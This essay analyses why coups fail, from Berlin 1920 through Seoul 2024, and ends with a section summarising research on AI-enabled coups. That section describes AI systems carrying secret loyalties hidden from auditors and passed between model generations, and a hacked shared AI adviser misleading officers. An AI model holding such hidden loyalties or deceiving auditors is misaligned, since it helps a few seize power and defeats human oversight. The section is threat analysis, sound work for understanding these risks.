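Talking Points Memo argues that failed coup leaders who escape punishment are more likely to make a political comeback. Prison does not always prevent one, however. Hugo Chávez, one of its examples, went to jail for a failed coup in Venezuela in 1992 and won the presidency in 1998. In September 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court sentenced former president Jair Bolsonaro to 27 years and three months for plotting a coup after he lost the 2022 election. He is serving the sentence under house arrest, and on 6 December 2026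 a majority of the court voted to uphold a law that could shorten it, according to The Straits Times' *Majority of Brazil's top court backs law* (2026).

For officers, losing their commission may matter more than the length of their prison term. De Bruin and Sullivan point out that officers who leave the military lose the weapons and troops they would need for another attempt, whereas politicians can keep popular support after leaving office. Spain let both Tejero and Sáenz de Ynestrillas remain officers after convicting them for the 1978 plot. It could have dismissed them without imposing long prison sentences, and this would have made it harder for Tejero to lead 200 Civil Guards into parliament.

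## Mass refusal or divided officers: how scholars have explained the failures

Scholars have explained the failures in Berlin and Algiers in two main ways. Those who study civil resistance argue that the plotters could not rule a society that would not obey them, while those who study military coups argue that too few officers joined the plotters.

### An unwilling society

Donald Goodspeed and S. E. Finer, in books published in 1962, both took the failures as evidence that no one can govern an organised society by force against its will. Goodspeed's *The Conspirators* is a history of several armed attempts to seize power, including Kapp's, and Finer's *The Man on Horseback* is a general theory of soldiers in politics.

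Finer argues that any army has two weaknesses as a ruler. It cannot administer a complex country by itself, so it depends on civil servants, bankers and railway workers. It also lacks a moral right to rule, so those people have little reason besides fear to obey it. He thinks both weaknesses matter more where citizens value their institutions and belong to unions, parties and churches that can act together.

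This explanation fits Berlin well, since Kapp depended on officials, who did not recognise him, and on workers, whose unions could stop the trains. But few Germans can have been deeply attached to a republic that was sixteen months old, and Brecht's answer to Kapp's man was about who could lawfully give Brecht orders.

Powell and Thyne point out that Finer was interested in military "intervention" in civilian affairs generally, which would include generals who put pressure on a government without replacing it. By that measure, the record of these democracies looks worse, because soldiers got much of what they wanted in Paris in 1958 and perhaps in Rome in 1964.

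### The first hours

*Coup d'État*, Edward Luttwak's 1968 manual, treats a coup as a planning problem. Its tables and figures cover which units could intervene, how to infiltrate them and how long each team needs to reach its target. On this view, plotters win if they neutralise the loyal units before anyone can organise a response, so the armed forces settle the outcome before the public can do much.

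In his 2016 preface, Luttwak calls guns "an aid to persuasion" and says that coups rarely succeed if the plotters use them much. He also argues that a ruler's best protection is to keep several separate armed forces, so that none has a monopoly. In 1977 South Korea merged three military security agencies into one, at American urging. Two years later the new agency's commander, General Chun Doo-hwan, used it to seize power. Luttwak thinks Chun could not have done so if rival agencies had still existed.

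Algiers and Madrid fit Luttwak's account. In Algiers, Challe's men left the telephones working, so the government could reach its loyal commanders that night, and nobody seized Paris. In Madrid, the armoured division that was supposed to take the city mostly stayed put. Berlin is harder for him to explain, because Kapp lost even though the commanders there had refused to defend the government before Ehrhardt's troops arrived and no loyal unit attacked those troops afterwards.

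Manuals for plotters also recommend capturing the head of government. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, notes that researchers had not tested whether this makes a coup more likely to succeed, and examines that question along with the role of presidential guards. The failures in Berlin, Algiers and Spain are at least compatible with the manuals' advice. Ebert left Berlin before the troops arrived, and the Algiers plotters never reached de Gaulle. Tejero captured almost the whole Spanish government, but the king could still telephone the generals.

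### Civil resistance as an explanation and a policy

Roberts (1975) studied Berlin and Algiers together as cases of civil resistance. In a passage that Zunes quotes, he argues that Kapp and Challe shared a "common delusion" that everyone would follow once they put themselves forward. The two men lost heart when people did not follow and their military resources disappeared. Roberts concludes that against such men "even token civilian opposition can have a disproportionate effect".

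The diagnosis fits Challe, whose former colleague had wrongly told him that Algeria would follow. It fits Lüttwitz less well, because half his commanders had told him in 1919 that they opposed coercion. Roberts argues more broadly that armies, especially conscript ones, are open to pressure from civilians. He thinks soldiers and governments can practise nonviolent resistance too, so de Gaulle's broadcast and the conscripts' disobedience both count as examples.

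Sharp and Jenkins turned this explanation into a defence policy with two principles. Citizens should reject the plotters' right to govern and refuse to cooperate with them. If both efforts succeed, the coup may "die of political starvation". Sharp and Jenkins want governments and civil institutions to prepare this resistance in advance, because the resisters in all their cases had to improvise. They warn against relying on crowds to guard a parliament building, because troops willing to kill enough people can take any building, and the public may then wrongly conclude that parliament itself no longer exists.

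Their evidence is the failed coups in Berlin in 1920, Algiers in 1961 and Moscow in August 1991, when Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and gave up within three days. Three successes show that such a defence can work, but not how often it does.

The civil-resistance accounts also rely heavily on each other. Sharp and Jenkins base their version of Algiers on Roberts and include Goodspeed among their sources for Berlin. Zunes cites Sharp and Jenkins for his summary of Berlin but adds a detail they do not mention, that the plotters could not find secretaries to type their memos. Agreement among these accounts is therefore weaker confirmation than if each had been based on archival research.

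### Expectations among soldiers

In *Seizing Power*, Singh draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a list of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. He looks closely at ten coups in Ghana between 1967 and 1981, sorting them by whether they began among top officers, middle-ranking officers or ordinary soldiers. Comparing coups in one country helps because the national culture and much of the army's structure stay roughly the same while the outcomes differ.

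He uses the phrase "making a fact" for the way plotters make victory look inevitable. According to a review in Australian Outlook, this means bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already defected.

The European cases are consistent with his finding that senior generals' coups do better. Lüttwitz, Challe and Milans were all generals, but each lacked the authority that normally goes with the rank. Lüttwitz had just lost his command, Challe had given his up the year before, and Milans controlled only one region out of eleven. None of them could call the whole army's commanders to a meeting and present the coup as settled. Their opponents still had such authority. Gabeiras could send orders to every region, and de Gaulle could address every soldier who had a radio.

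Ghana may be a poor guide to how much civilians matter in an industrial democracy. When a government depends on railways, banks and a large civil service, more people can obstruct its new rulers. Singh's other main case is Moscow in 1991, which Sharp and Jenkins cite as a success for civil resistance.

### Twelve cases of resistance

Zunes criticises Singh for playing down the role of civilians. He argues that even if elites decide the outcome, the population may influence their decision.

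His own study pairs twelve cases under six headings. The headings range from resistance that reversed a coup, as in Moscow, to resistance that failed, as in Honduras in 2009 and the Maldives in 2012. For each case he records who resisted, how they resisted and how harsh the repression was, and he grades the resisters' planning and nonviolent discipline. He rates Algiers "medium" on planning and "high" on discipline.

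Zunes's choice of cases limits what his comparison can show. He leaves out Berlin, Madrid and several other coups, explaining that elites reversed some of them without much help from civil society. We would need those cases to find out whether coups fail just as often without mass resistance. He suggests that the prospect of resistance may have influenced the elites even there. That is possible, but for the Madrid coup, the surviving evidence about the captains general mostly concerns whether other regions would move and what the king wanted.

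Zunes also defines civil resistance broadly. For Algiers, he lists the elected government and the lower ranks of the army among its main actors, alongside trade unionists. If a president's orders and soldiers' disobedience count as civil resistance, most failed coups involve it.

### What the datasets count

Powell and Thyne built their dataset from 14 earlier ones, which together listed 2,141 possible events. They checked the doubtful entries against news reports and rejected about 800, most often because they found no evidence of the event, nobody had openly tried to take power, or the attackers were rebels from outside the state. The final list has 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded and 230 failed. Only 12 were in Europe, and a third of those succeeded.

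The Kapp Putsch is too early for the Powell and Thyne list. Under the list's rules, Algiers and Madrid both count as failed attempts, because soldiers acted openly and illegally in each and neither group held power for seven days. Algiers is a slightly less clear case, because the codebook excludes events that do not aim to overthrow the chief executive, and Challe said he meant to hand de Gaulle a pacified Algeria. It qualifies if one accepts the Constitutional Council's view that the rebels wanted to bring down the government.

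Other datasets draw the lines elsewhere:

- Marshall and Marshall (2016), in *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook*, require a new ruler to exercise authority for at least a month before they call a coup successful. They have separate categories for plots and alleged plots, which would suit the two Italian plans better. Algiers and Madrid would still be failed attempts.
- The Cline Center, in a version that runs from 1945 to 2023, lists 443 successful coups, 352 failed attempts and 205 conspiracies. Without the conspiracies, 56% succeeded, compared with just under 50% in Powell and Thyne's list.
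- Chin, Carter and Wright (2021), in *Varieties of Coups D'état*, add who made each coup, what they wanted and how they were connected to the existing regime.

These totals are still changing. In August 2026 Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger and said further updates would substantially revise their data.

The rules for success also favour one side of the argument, because a seven-day limit mostly measures whether plotters managed to seize power, the stage that Luttwak and Singh study. Civil resistance often takes longer. The Thai army's seizure of power in February 1991 counts as a success under the seven-day limit. But the general who had become prime minister resigned fifteen months later, after more than half a million people protested in Bangkok, and Zunes counts this as a coup that civilians reversed.

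Like Thailand's coup, many others have had short-lived results. Dahl and Gleditsch (2023) report in *Clouds with silver linings* that fewer than half of coup leaders stay in power for two years, though most of the others probably fall to rivals rather than strikers.

### Protest and the success of coups

To separate the two explanations, one would want to compare how often coups fail with and without civilian resistance. The main statistical studies examine related questions instead.

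*Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, by Casper and Tyson (2014), models how protest against a government affects the elites who might overthrow it. An officer who thinks the president is unpopular does not know whether other officers agree. A large protest gives them all the same evidence at once, and each knows that the others have seen it. Officers therefore "overreact", responding more strongly than they would if they had received the same information privately. The model predicts that protest encourages coups more where the media are free, because the signal is more public there. The data support this prediction.

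Johnson and Thyne (2018), in *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty*, also argue that protest helps plotters coordinate. They expect the effect to be strongest when protest is nonviolent or near the capital. Peace Science Digest concludes from their work that protest around the capital can help predict a coup.

In both studies the protesters oppose the sitting government, so protest makes a coup more likely. By the same reasoning, once a coup has begun, protests against the plotters should make it more likely to fail, because they show every officer that the coup is unpopular and that the other officers know it. This is a reasonable extension of Casper and Tyson's model, but their test does not cover it.

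Dahl and Gleditsch study what happens to a country's institutions after a coup. They find that coups tend to lead to more democracy when they coincide with popular mobilisation, while successful coups without it tend to lead to more autocracy. They do not measure whether mobilisation makes coups fail, but they report that only 13% of coups happen in the same calendar year as popular mobilisation.

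If the same share applied to Powell and Thyne's list, about 59 of the 457 attempts would have happened in a year with mobilisation. Even if all 59 failed because of it, which is certainly too generous, 171 of the 230 failures, or about three-quarters, would have happened in a year without mobilisation. The two studies may not cover the same coups, and an annual measure of popular mobilisation may miss something as brief as the French strike of 1961. Even so, most failed coups probably fail without mass resistance. This is less certain for industrial democracies, which supply very few of the cases.

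### Which refusal came first

In each of the three open attempts, people in senior posts refused to cooperate before any mass refusal. State secretaries in Berlin turned Kapp away on Saturday morning, two days before the strike became national. Admiral Querville and General Simon declared their loyalty on the first night in Algiers, well before de Gaulle's broadcast. Within the first hour in Madrid, the king had refused to see Armada, and no mass refusal followed before Tejero surrendered. In the Borghese plot, the only refusal that might have mattered was by the Carabinieri, and it may not have happened.

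This order gives only modest support to the view that a few influential people decided the outcome, because early refusers may have expected others to back them. Berlin's officials knew how strong the unions were, and Pabst's draft decree against strikes shows that right-wing officers were also considering union strength in 1919. The first refusal in Berlin also hurt the government, because it came from commanders who would not defend it.

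### Without the strike, or without the officers

If the German unions had not called a strike, Kapp would still have lacked a working administration, and most of the army outside Berlin and the east would still have been waiting. But he would have had trains, telephones and newspapers to persuade them, and less reason to start bargaining on Monday. Some officials might have gradually returned to work. He would probably have lasted longer, and might have forced the government to accept some of Lüttwitz's demands. If instead the officials had accepted him and only the workers had refused, events in Munich and the eastern provinces suggest that the strikers would have struggled to remove him that week.

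In Algiers the conscripts' refusal probably shortened the revolt more than it changed the result. Had the senior commanders joined Challe, the conscripts would have mattered much more, as the main obstacle left inside Algeria. The politicians in Paris might then have given way, as they did in May 1958, when the army in Algeria was far more united.

In Madrid, events would have unfolded almost the same way without the public's involvement, but they could have gone very differently if senior officers had not hesitated. According to Quintana Lacaci's notes, three more regions might have joined the coup if Elícegui in Zaragoza had done so. There would then have been troops in several cities by the morning of 24 February, and the unions would have had a reason to call a general strike.

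### Coups that failed without mass refusal

The 1981 coup attempt in Spain also shows that a coup in an industrial democracy can fail without mass refusal. Mass refusal is not always enough to stop a coup, either. Coups succeeded despite it in Honduras and the Maldives, although neither country is much like Germany or France.

Coups that failed because of civilians alone, while the officers all backed them, are harder to find. The nearest case in Zunes's study is Argentina in April 1987. Officers who faced prosecution for crimes under the military dictatorship occupied several bases and demanded an amnesty. Other troops refused the army chief's order to suppress them. About 500 civilians then gathered at the base in Córdoba and marched in, and 80 officers surrendered. About 400,000 people rallied in Buenos Aires, and the unions called a general strike. President Raúl Alfonsín went to the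 main rebel base and negotiated an end to the revolt.

Civilians in Argentina appear to have done what loyal soldiers would not. But most of the army was hesitating and had not joined the rebels, who never said they wanted to overthrow President Alfonsín. Under Powell and Thyne's rules, the episode might not count as a coup attempt.

The tests support a limited conclusion. Elite defection contributed to the failure of every open attempt, and in Madrid it was enough on its own. Mass noncooperation mattered most in Berlin, where the plotters held the capital long enough to need clerks and railway workers.

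### Where the two views meet

Part of the dispute comes from confusing the distinction between soldiers and civilians with the one between a few influential people and large numbers. Some of the most important refusals fit neither school's usual account.

| | Soldiers | Civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few influential people | Naval and regional commanders in Algeria; captains general in Spain | State secretaries in Berlin; King Juan Carlos, who was also supreme commander |
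| Large numbers | Conscripts in Algeria | Strikers in Germany |

Singh's theory is about officers weighing which side will win, so it explains little about the Berlin state secretaries, who were civilian officials. Sharp and Jenkins explain their refusal better, since they include officials among the people whose cooperation plotters need. But the refusal involved a few dozen senior men, far fewer people than a general strike.

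The two views are most alike when a strike or a crowd changes what officers expect, as in the ten-regiment example. Roberts's remark about token opposition makes most sense this way, since a one-hour strike like the French one can do little except send a signal.

Moscow in 1991 is a better-documented example. The resistance leaders' call for a general strike went largely unheeded, but tens of thousands of people gathered to protect the Russian parliament building. The plotters planned an assault, but according to Sharp and Jenkins, the commanders of the paratroops and the air force refused to take part, as did the head of the KGB unit that was to lead it, who said, "I won't go against the people." Their refusal stopped the attack, and the crowd was one reason they refused. Zunes himself notes that the crowds were small for a country of that size and that divisions among the rulers partly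 made up for this.

### Where they still conflict

Singh and Roberts disagree about what moves soldiers. Singh argues that officers act much less on their political opinions than on their guesses about what other officers will do. Roberts thinks civilian opinion can change how troops behave. The behaviour of the captains general in Spain mostly supports Singh, since several of them sympathised with the coup but waited for each other. The conscripts in Algeria are better evidence for Roberts. They disliked the coup because they wanted to go home, and their families and voters at home wanted the same. Each may be right about a different rank, because a conscript who stays in barracks risks less than a general who declares for one side.

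The theories also lead to different precautions. Sharp and Jenkins would teach officials, journalists and unions how to refuse to cooperate. Luttwak's preface describes rulers who split their armed forces and set rival agencies to spy on them, which is expensive and poorly suited to a democracy. If Singh is right, a government should protect its ability to tell every commander quickly that the coup is failing. Spain's government could still do this in 1981 because Gabeiras and the king had working telephones.

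The theories disagree most about a coup that has the whole army behind it and most of an industrial society against it. Singh's theory suggests that the plotters would win, because no officer would expect another to change sides. Sharp and Jenkins would expect the plotters to run short of money, information and willing staff until they had to give up. None of the three open attempts was such a case, because the army was divided or waiting in each. Honduras counts against Sharp and Jenkins, though they could answer that nobody had prepared the population to resist. Thailand counts partly in their favour, but resistance there took more than a year to succeed, and troops shot into crowds of unarmed protesters before the generals gave way.

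## Seoul, December 2024: soldiers who held back

At 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television. Soldiers and police moved on the National Assembly and the election commission. At 1:02 a.m., with special forces inside the building, 190 of the Assembly's 300 members voted to lift martial law. The troops began to leave within ten minutes, and Yoon agreed to lift it before dawn.

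Yoon was attempting a self-coup, so the soldiers' orders came from their lawful commander in chief. Loyalty to the chain of command, which had worked against Tejero in Madrid, therefore helped Yoon, and soldiers could hinder him only by disobeying or delaying.

### Ministers who objected

The opposition controlled the Assembly, had proposed 22 motions to impeach officials since Yoon took office, and was cutting his budget for 2025. Yoon also suspected fraud in the April 2024 parliamentary election, a claim the authorities had repeatedly rejected.

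Yoon reportedly raised the idea of martial law at a dinner in March 2024, where his defence minister and intelligence chief both opposed it. In September he replaced the defence minister with Kim Yong-hyun, whom he had known since high school. At his confirmation hearing, Kim dismissed talk of martial law as out of date and asked, "Do you think the military would even follow the order?" A president planning a self-coup can remove an opposing minister months in advance, which neither Lüttwitz nor Challe could do.

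Shortly before the broadcast, Yoon called 11 cabinet members to his office. Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, reports that several of them, including the prime minister, testified that he announced his decision without asking for their views. Nine other members got no invitation or heard about the meeting too late. Most of the cabinet reportedly opposed the plan, but the meeting lasted about five minutes and their objections had no effect.

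At least one minister cooperated with the martial law bid. Prosecutors said the justice minister checked in the early hours whether the prisons had room for Yoon's critics, according to the South China Morning Post's *South Korea's ex-justice minister jailed for 25 years over martial law bid* (2026).

### The race to hold a vote

South Korea's president must lift martial law if a majority of all members of the Assembly demands it. Yoon therefore had to prevent the Assembly from reaching 151 votes.

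Police had blocked the entrances to the Assembly by 11:04 pm. At 11:25 the army chief of staff, General Park An-su, whom Yoon had made martial law commander, issued a decree banning strikes and all political activity, including the Assembly's. Police then shut everyone out, including members. Some members climbed the fences with help from civilians. The opposition leader, Lee Jae Myung, livestreamed his climb and urged people to come to the Assembly.

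Special forces reached the main building by helicopter at about 11:57 pm. Staff had piled furniture against the doors, and they sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers. Soldiers broke windows and climbed in at about 12:36 am. The session opened at 12:48.

Around then, Yoon ordered the commanders to clear the chamber. *SPECIAL NOTE* (2025), an English translation of the Constitutional Court's verdict on his impeachment, quotes him as telling the head of the Army Special Warfare Command and others to "break down the doors, go in and drag out all the people". Nobody carried out the order, and the members, 18 of them from Yoon's own party, voted 190 to 0. Soldiers started withdrawing at 1:11, more than three hours before Yoon accepted the result.

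### Who refused what

| Order or request | Who received it | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Let the helicopters through restricted airspace | Capital Defense Command | Refused repeatedly from 10:48, then agreed at 11:31 |
| Help to find and arrest politicians | Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service | Refused, by his own testimony, and Yoon then fired him |
| Track the same politicians | Cho Ji-ho, national police chief | Ignored the request, by his own testimony |
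| Seal off the Assembly | Cho Ji-ho | Obeyed |
| Drag the members out | Generals Kwak Jong-keun and Lee Jin-woo | Kwak says he told his men to stay out of the chamber; Lee passed the order on, but nobody carried it out |
| Enter the election commission's headquarters | A small group of soldiers | Obeyed, took staff members' phones and filmed the computers |
| Go to the commission's training centre | Counterintelligence troops | Questioned the order, drove slowly and stopped at rest areas |
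| Help cut power and water to critical news organisations | The national fire agency | Passed the request down, but nothing happened |

The helicopter delay may have mattered most. If the command had cleared the flights at 10:48 and the rest of the journey had taken the same time, the first soldiers would have arrived at about 11:14, probably before most members were inside. But the officers who held up the flights said only that they did not know what they were for. They may have been following procedure rather than trying to resist martial law, and their commander, Lee Jin-woo, was sending troops to the Assembly.

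Kwak, who led the Army Special Warfare Command, is the hardest of the generals to judge. Earlier governments had passed him over for promotion three times before Yoon made him a lieutenant general. Three days after the attempt, he told opposition lawmakers that he had considered the order to remove members clearly illegal and had defied it. He also said he had kept live ammunition from individual soldiers, which one of his brigade commanders confirmed. But the court that tried him found that he had taken the leading role in sending special forces to the Assembly and trying to prevent the vote. Both accounts can be true if he obeyed his orders until the one to remove the members.

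Most of the soldiers' accounts are anonymous. Many said that they did not know their destination until they were on the way, and that they deliberately moved slowly once they understood the task. Like Tejero's Civil Guards, they had no chance to refuse beforehand and then proved of little use. According to a member of parliament, some of the troops bound for the election commission passed the time eating instant noodles at a convenience store, and a brigadier general assaulted a major for questioning the mission.

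### What the courts said about restraint

The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025. It said that the Assembly could vote so quickly because of the citizens' resistance and "the passive performance of duties by the military and police". It added that this did not make Yoon's conduct any less serious.

A criminal court in Seoul reached a similar view when it sentenced five commanders on 21 September 2026. Choi (2026), in *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형* ("Prison for all the martial law commanders"), reports that the judges counted in the men's favour that Lee Jin-woo had told his troops to go unarmed and that Park An-su had forbidden the special forces to use tasers or blank rounds. But they attributed the lack of direct force by Lee's troops partly to field officers and soldiers who did as little as possible, and to citizens who resisted.

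The judges who gave Yoon a life sentence in February 2026 explained the restraint differently. According to Financial News (2026), they counted it in his favour that he had tried to keep physical force to a minimum and that hardly any soldiers had carried live ammunition. That may have been his plan for the start of the evening, but it is hard to reconcile with an order to break down the doors.

### Sentences and appeals

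The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) lists the commanders' sentences. Yeo In-hyung, the counterintelligence chief, received 18 years; Lee Jin-woo, 15; Moon Sang-ho, the military intelligence commander, 12; Park An-su, 10; and Kwak, 9. Kwak received the shortest sentence because he had cooperated with investigators from the beginning. The special counsel, the independent prosecutor in these cases, had asked for 20 to 30 years and said it would study the judgment before deciding whether to appeal.

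In the February trial, the court also sentenced Kim Yong-hyun to 30 years and Cho Ji-ho to 12, according to Korean Law Demystified!'s *Former President Yoon Suk-yeol Sentenced to Life Imprisonment for Leading Insurrection* (2026). Cho, the police chief, had refused to track politicians, but the court still punished him for sealing off the Assembly. These sentences give future officers a strong reason to refuse such orders from the start, since Kwak got nine years even though he says he refused the last one.

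Yoon has faced several trials of his own:

| Charge | Latest ruling | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading an insurrection | Life in prison, February 2026 | Under appeal |
| Bypassing the cabinet, falsifying the proclamation and resisting arrest | Seven years, upheld in July 2026 | Final |
| Sending drones into North Korea | Reduced from 30 years to 23 on 4 December 2026 | Decided by the appeal court |
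| Perjury | Acquittal, confirmed in November 2026 | Final |

The Seoul High Court will rule on the appeal in former President Yoon's insurrection case on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). The special counsel has again asked for the death penalty. The law allows only death or life imprisonment for the leader of an insurrection, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's special counsel seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon* (2026). The Supreme Court has confirmed Yoon's acquittal in a perjury case, his first final acquittal, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026).

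### Yoon's defence

Yoon still says that he declared martial law to warn the opposition-controlled parliament, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026). If so, the soldiers' restraint had little effect on the outcome, because he never meant them to take over. Some facts support his account. He sent about 1,580 troops, fewer than a third of the number that occupied Berlin in 1920. He had a night-time curfew removed from the draft decree, and he lifted martial law after six hours.

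The evidence against Yoon is stronger. The Constitutional Court rejected his defence that the declaration was only a warning, because he had also used soldiers and police to obstruct the Assembly. His defence minister had the counterintelligence chief trace 14 people for possible arrest, including the Assembly's speaker and the party leaders. Yoon had also told the finance minister to prepare a budget for an emergency legislature, which would serve no purpose in a warning. The judge Eungi Hong, in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* (2025), stresses the court's view that the law recognises no "warning" form of martial law. That view settles whether the declaration was legal, but it is weaker evidence of what Yoon privately intended.

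The drone case is more direct evidence of Yoon's intentions. On 4 December 2026 the appeal court found that he had approved drone flights into North Korea to create the conditions for martial law (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026). He was apparently trying to provoke an attack that would justify using the army at home.

### Poor planning or refusal

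Another view is that the attempt failed mainly because Yoon and Kim Yong-hyun planned it badly. The February court said the plan did not appear thorough, according to Bernama, and Daily Sabah's *Ex-South Korean President Yoon gets life sentence for insurrection* calls it a "poorly-planned power grab". The police left fences that a politician could climb, and nobody arranged the airspace clearance in advance. The order to clear the chamber came when members were about to vote, so even willing soldiers would have had only minutes to carry it out.

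Some of this poor planning probably came from fear of refusal. Yoon already knew that two of his most senior security officials opposed martial law. Briefing more people would have improved the plan but also given them time to object or warn the Assembly. The secrecy left the airspace officers unable to approve the flights and the special forces unprepared for a building full of politicians and staff.

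Others give most of the credit to the public. In The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader*, the Stanford lecturer Daniel Sneider puts the immediate and massive reaction of civil society first. People at the Assembly helped members get in and slowed the soldiers, but mass noncooperation in the wider country had no time to matter. The largest trade union federation called a general strike, but martial law ended before most people would have started work.

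The attempt most plausibly failed because poor planning made the outcome depend on less than an hour, and people at the Assembly and reluctant soldiers used up that time. A better-prepared force could have occupied the chamber before the members arrived, and the soldiers' reluctance would then have mattered much less.

### Refusing rebels and refusing a president

In the earlier coups, someone who refused the plotters could usually say that he was obeying somebody else, as Brecht did in Berlin.

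At 11 pm in Seoul, the president, the defence minister and the army chief of staff were on the same side, so a soldier could not refuse one by obeying another. The defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, had already threatened commanders with punishment for insubordination. An officer who refused had to decide for himself that the order was illegal and accept the risk of being wrong. This may be why soldiers so often delayed instead of refusing openly, since delay is easier to explain to a superior.

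The Assembly's vote against martial law gave the soldiers another lawful authority to follow, much as de Gaulle's broadcast had in 1961, so commanders could withdraw without committing mutiny. The soldiers' delay worked because the Assembly needed only a few hours to vote and had a clear legal power to end martial law. In a country where parliament lacks that power, soldiers would have to stall for much longer, and a president could use the time to replace them.

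A self-coup also changes what officers expect each other to do. The plotters in the ten-regiment example start with two regiments, but a president starts with all ten formally under his command. Each officer who dislikes the order has to guess whether anyone else will refuse it. This may be another reason self-coups succeed more often than other coups.

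## The argument that AI removes the need for human cooperation

President Yoon was the army's lawful commander and still could not get soldiers to drag members of parliament out of the chamber. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by a research institute that studies advanced AI, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a future plotter might not need soldiers at all. Their argument has four steps:

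1. All rulers, including dictators, depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of all three groups, using robots and drones for the physical part.
3. The people who build or command these replacements could make them loyal to one person or a small group, openly or in secret.
4. A coup would then need very few people, and the new rulers could keep the country running through a strike.

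Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) had already made the point about soldiers, noting that a ruler need not worry about losing an autonomous weapon's support or giving it a raise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who builds an army and police force of drones and robots to suppress uprisings.

The second step requires AI far beyond what existed in April 2025. Forethought describes systems that outperform top human experts at tasks such as weapons design, public administration and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace a soldier or a labourer. It estimates that companies could run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030 if each copy needed no more computing power than a human brain. A copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year, about five times as many as a full-time employee, so these copies would equal 5 to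 50 billion workers. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about computing power, and it does not cover robots, which factories would still have to build. Forethought cites a rough cost of $18 an hour to run a humanoid robot, which could fall below $1 with mass production.

### The three risk factors

| Risk factor | What it means | What the AI must be able to do | Must the state already use the AI? |
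| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singular loyalty | The AI openly obeys one person or small group above the law and everyone else | Replace soldiers and officials | Yes |
| Secret loyalty | The AI appears to serve an institution but covertly serves someone else | Replace soldiers and officials, and hide its loyalty from expert auditors | Yes |
| Exclusive access | A few people have much better AI than everyone else | Outperform human experts at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design | Only if the plotters mean to hack the state's own AI |

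A head of state could openly ask for military AI that is loyal to them alone. Forethought expects pressure for military AI to obey the law, and does not think it would be blindly loyal by default. But a president is often commander-in-chief and has a legitimate reason to want military AI to follow orders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a developer trains military robots to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first. Davidson told AXRP that programming robots to obey only the president might be completely legal in the United States today, although he thinks it would violate the constitution's intent.

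Someone without that authority, such as the head of an AI company, could instead have AI systems train the next generation to be secretly loyal to them, and each generation could pass the loyalty on until it reached the army's AI systems. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but in 2025 Forethought called this deception basic and easy to discover. Anyone who had kept a copy of the model might also find the hidden loyalty years later with a better test.

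A small group with exclusive access to advanced AI could be dangerous even if the army had no autonomous weapons, because it might use the AI to design and build them in secret. The AI would need several abilities, which may not all develop at the same time. Davidson expects AI to master strategic planning later than coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers during training.

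In another of Forethought's scenarios, the military still relies on human soldiers, but plotters manipulate their expectations. Most officers use the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it to tell them all at once that the coup already has broad support. This would resemble the radio broadcast in Singh's theory, but each officer would receive the message privately, so it would probably be less effective unless the officers all knew that they shared an adviser.

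### How small a loyal force could be

Davidson applies his point about a tenth of an army to AI. He told AXRP that if 10% of the systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough.

In the ten-regiment example, a coup that only one regiment joins would normally fail, because the other nine might turn on it. If those nine are machines that do nothing when their orders conflict, the coup can succeed without the plotter having to deceive them or promise them anything. This is a problem for designers of military AI, because doing nothing looks like the cautious response to contradictory orders.

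But Davidson's 10% would only be enough to seize power. Idle machines would not collect taxes or run the railways, so the plotter would still need people to consolidate power, or AI that could replace them. Hadshar argues in *Extreme power concentration* that if machines did all economic and military work, strikes would lose their force because people would have no valuable labour to withhold. She reports that top AI researchers see a 50% chance that AI will be able to do all human tasks by 2047, though many people expect it much sooner.

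Strikes could remain powerful until automation was nearly complete. With nine tenths of the work automated, people could still stop the country if the remaining tenth included running the electricity grid.

### Helping soldiers and replacing them

Automated forces, in the sense that matters for coups, carry out military tasks without a soldier who could refuse the order. Most machines armies use in late 2026 probably do not meet that definition.

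Ukraine's ground robots completed a record 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. Russian drones had made the area near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles, so robots took over many supply runs, which account for the vast majority of their missions. They also evacuate the wounded, lay and clear mines, and sometimes attack. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, describes an assault with no soldiers alongside the robots, which Russian drones defeated.

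Russia uses ground robots too. Ukraine claims that it hit over 4,000 of them in 2026, and that these losses force Russia to send troops and armoured vehicles on supply runs instead (Vivdych, 2026). The number is doubtful, because the Ukrainian General Staff's separate count since 2022 is only 3,213. But if the claim about supply runs is right, the robots had been doing soldiers' work, and Russia still had soldiers who could take over.

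These robots replace soldiers in the most dangerous places but not in the chain of command. Almost every Ukrainian brigade now has a company or battalion for ground robots, whose soldiers could refuse an order by leaving the machines parked. An army may now need fewer people to agree to a supply run or an attack, but it still needs some.

If a program recommends a target, an officer can still decline to strike it, and if it drafts a payment, an official can still refuse to sign. The program replaces them only when it can order the strike or release the money itself. Even before then, they may become less likely to refuse if they get used to approving whatever it suggests.

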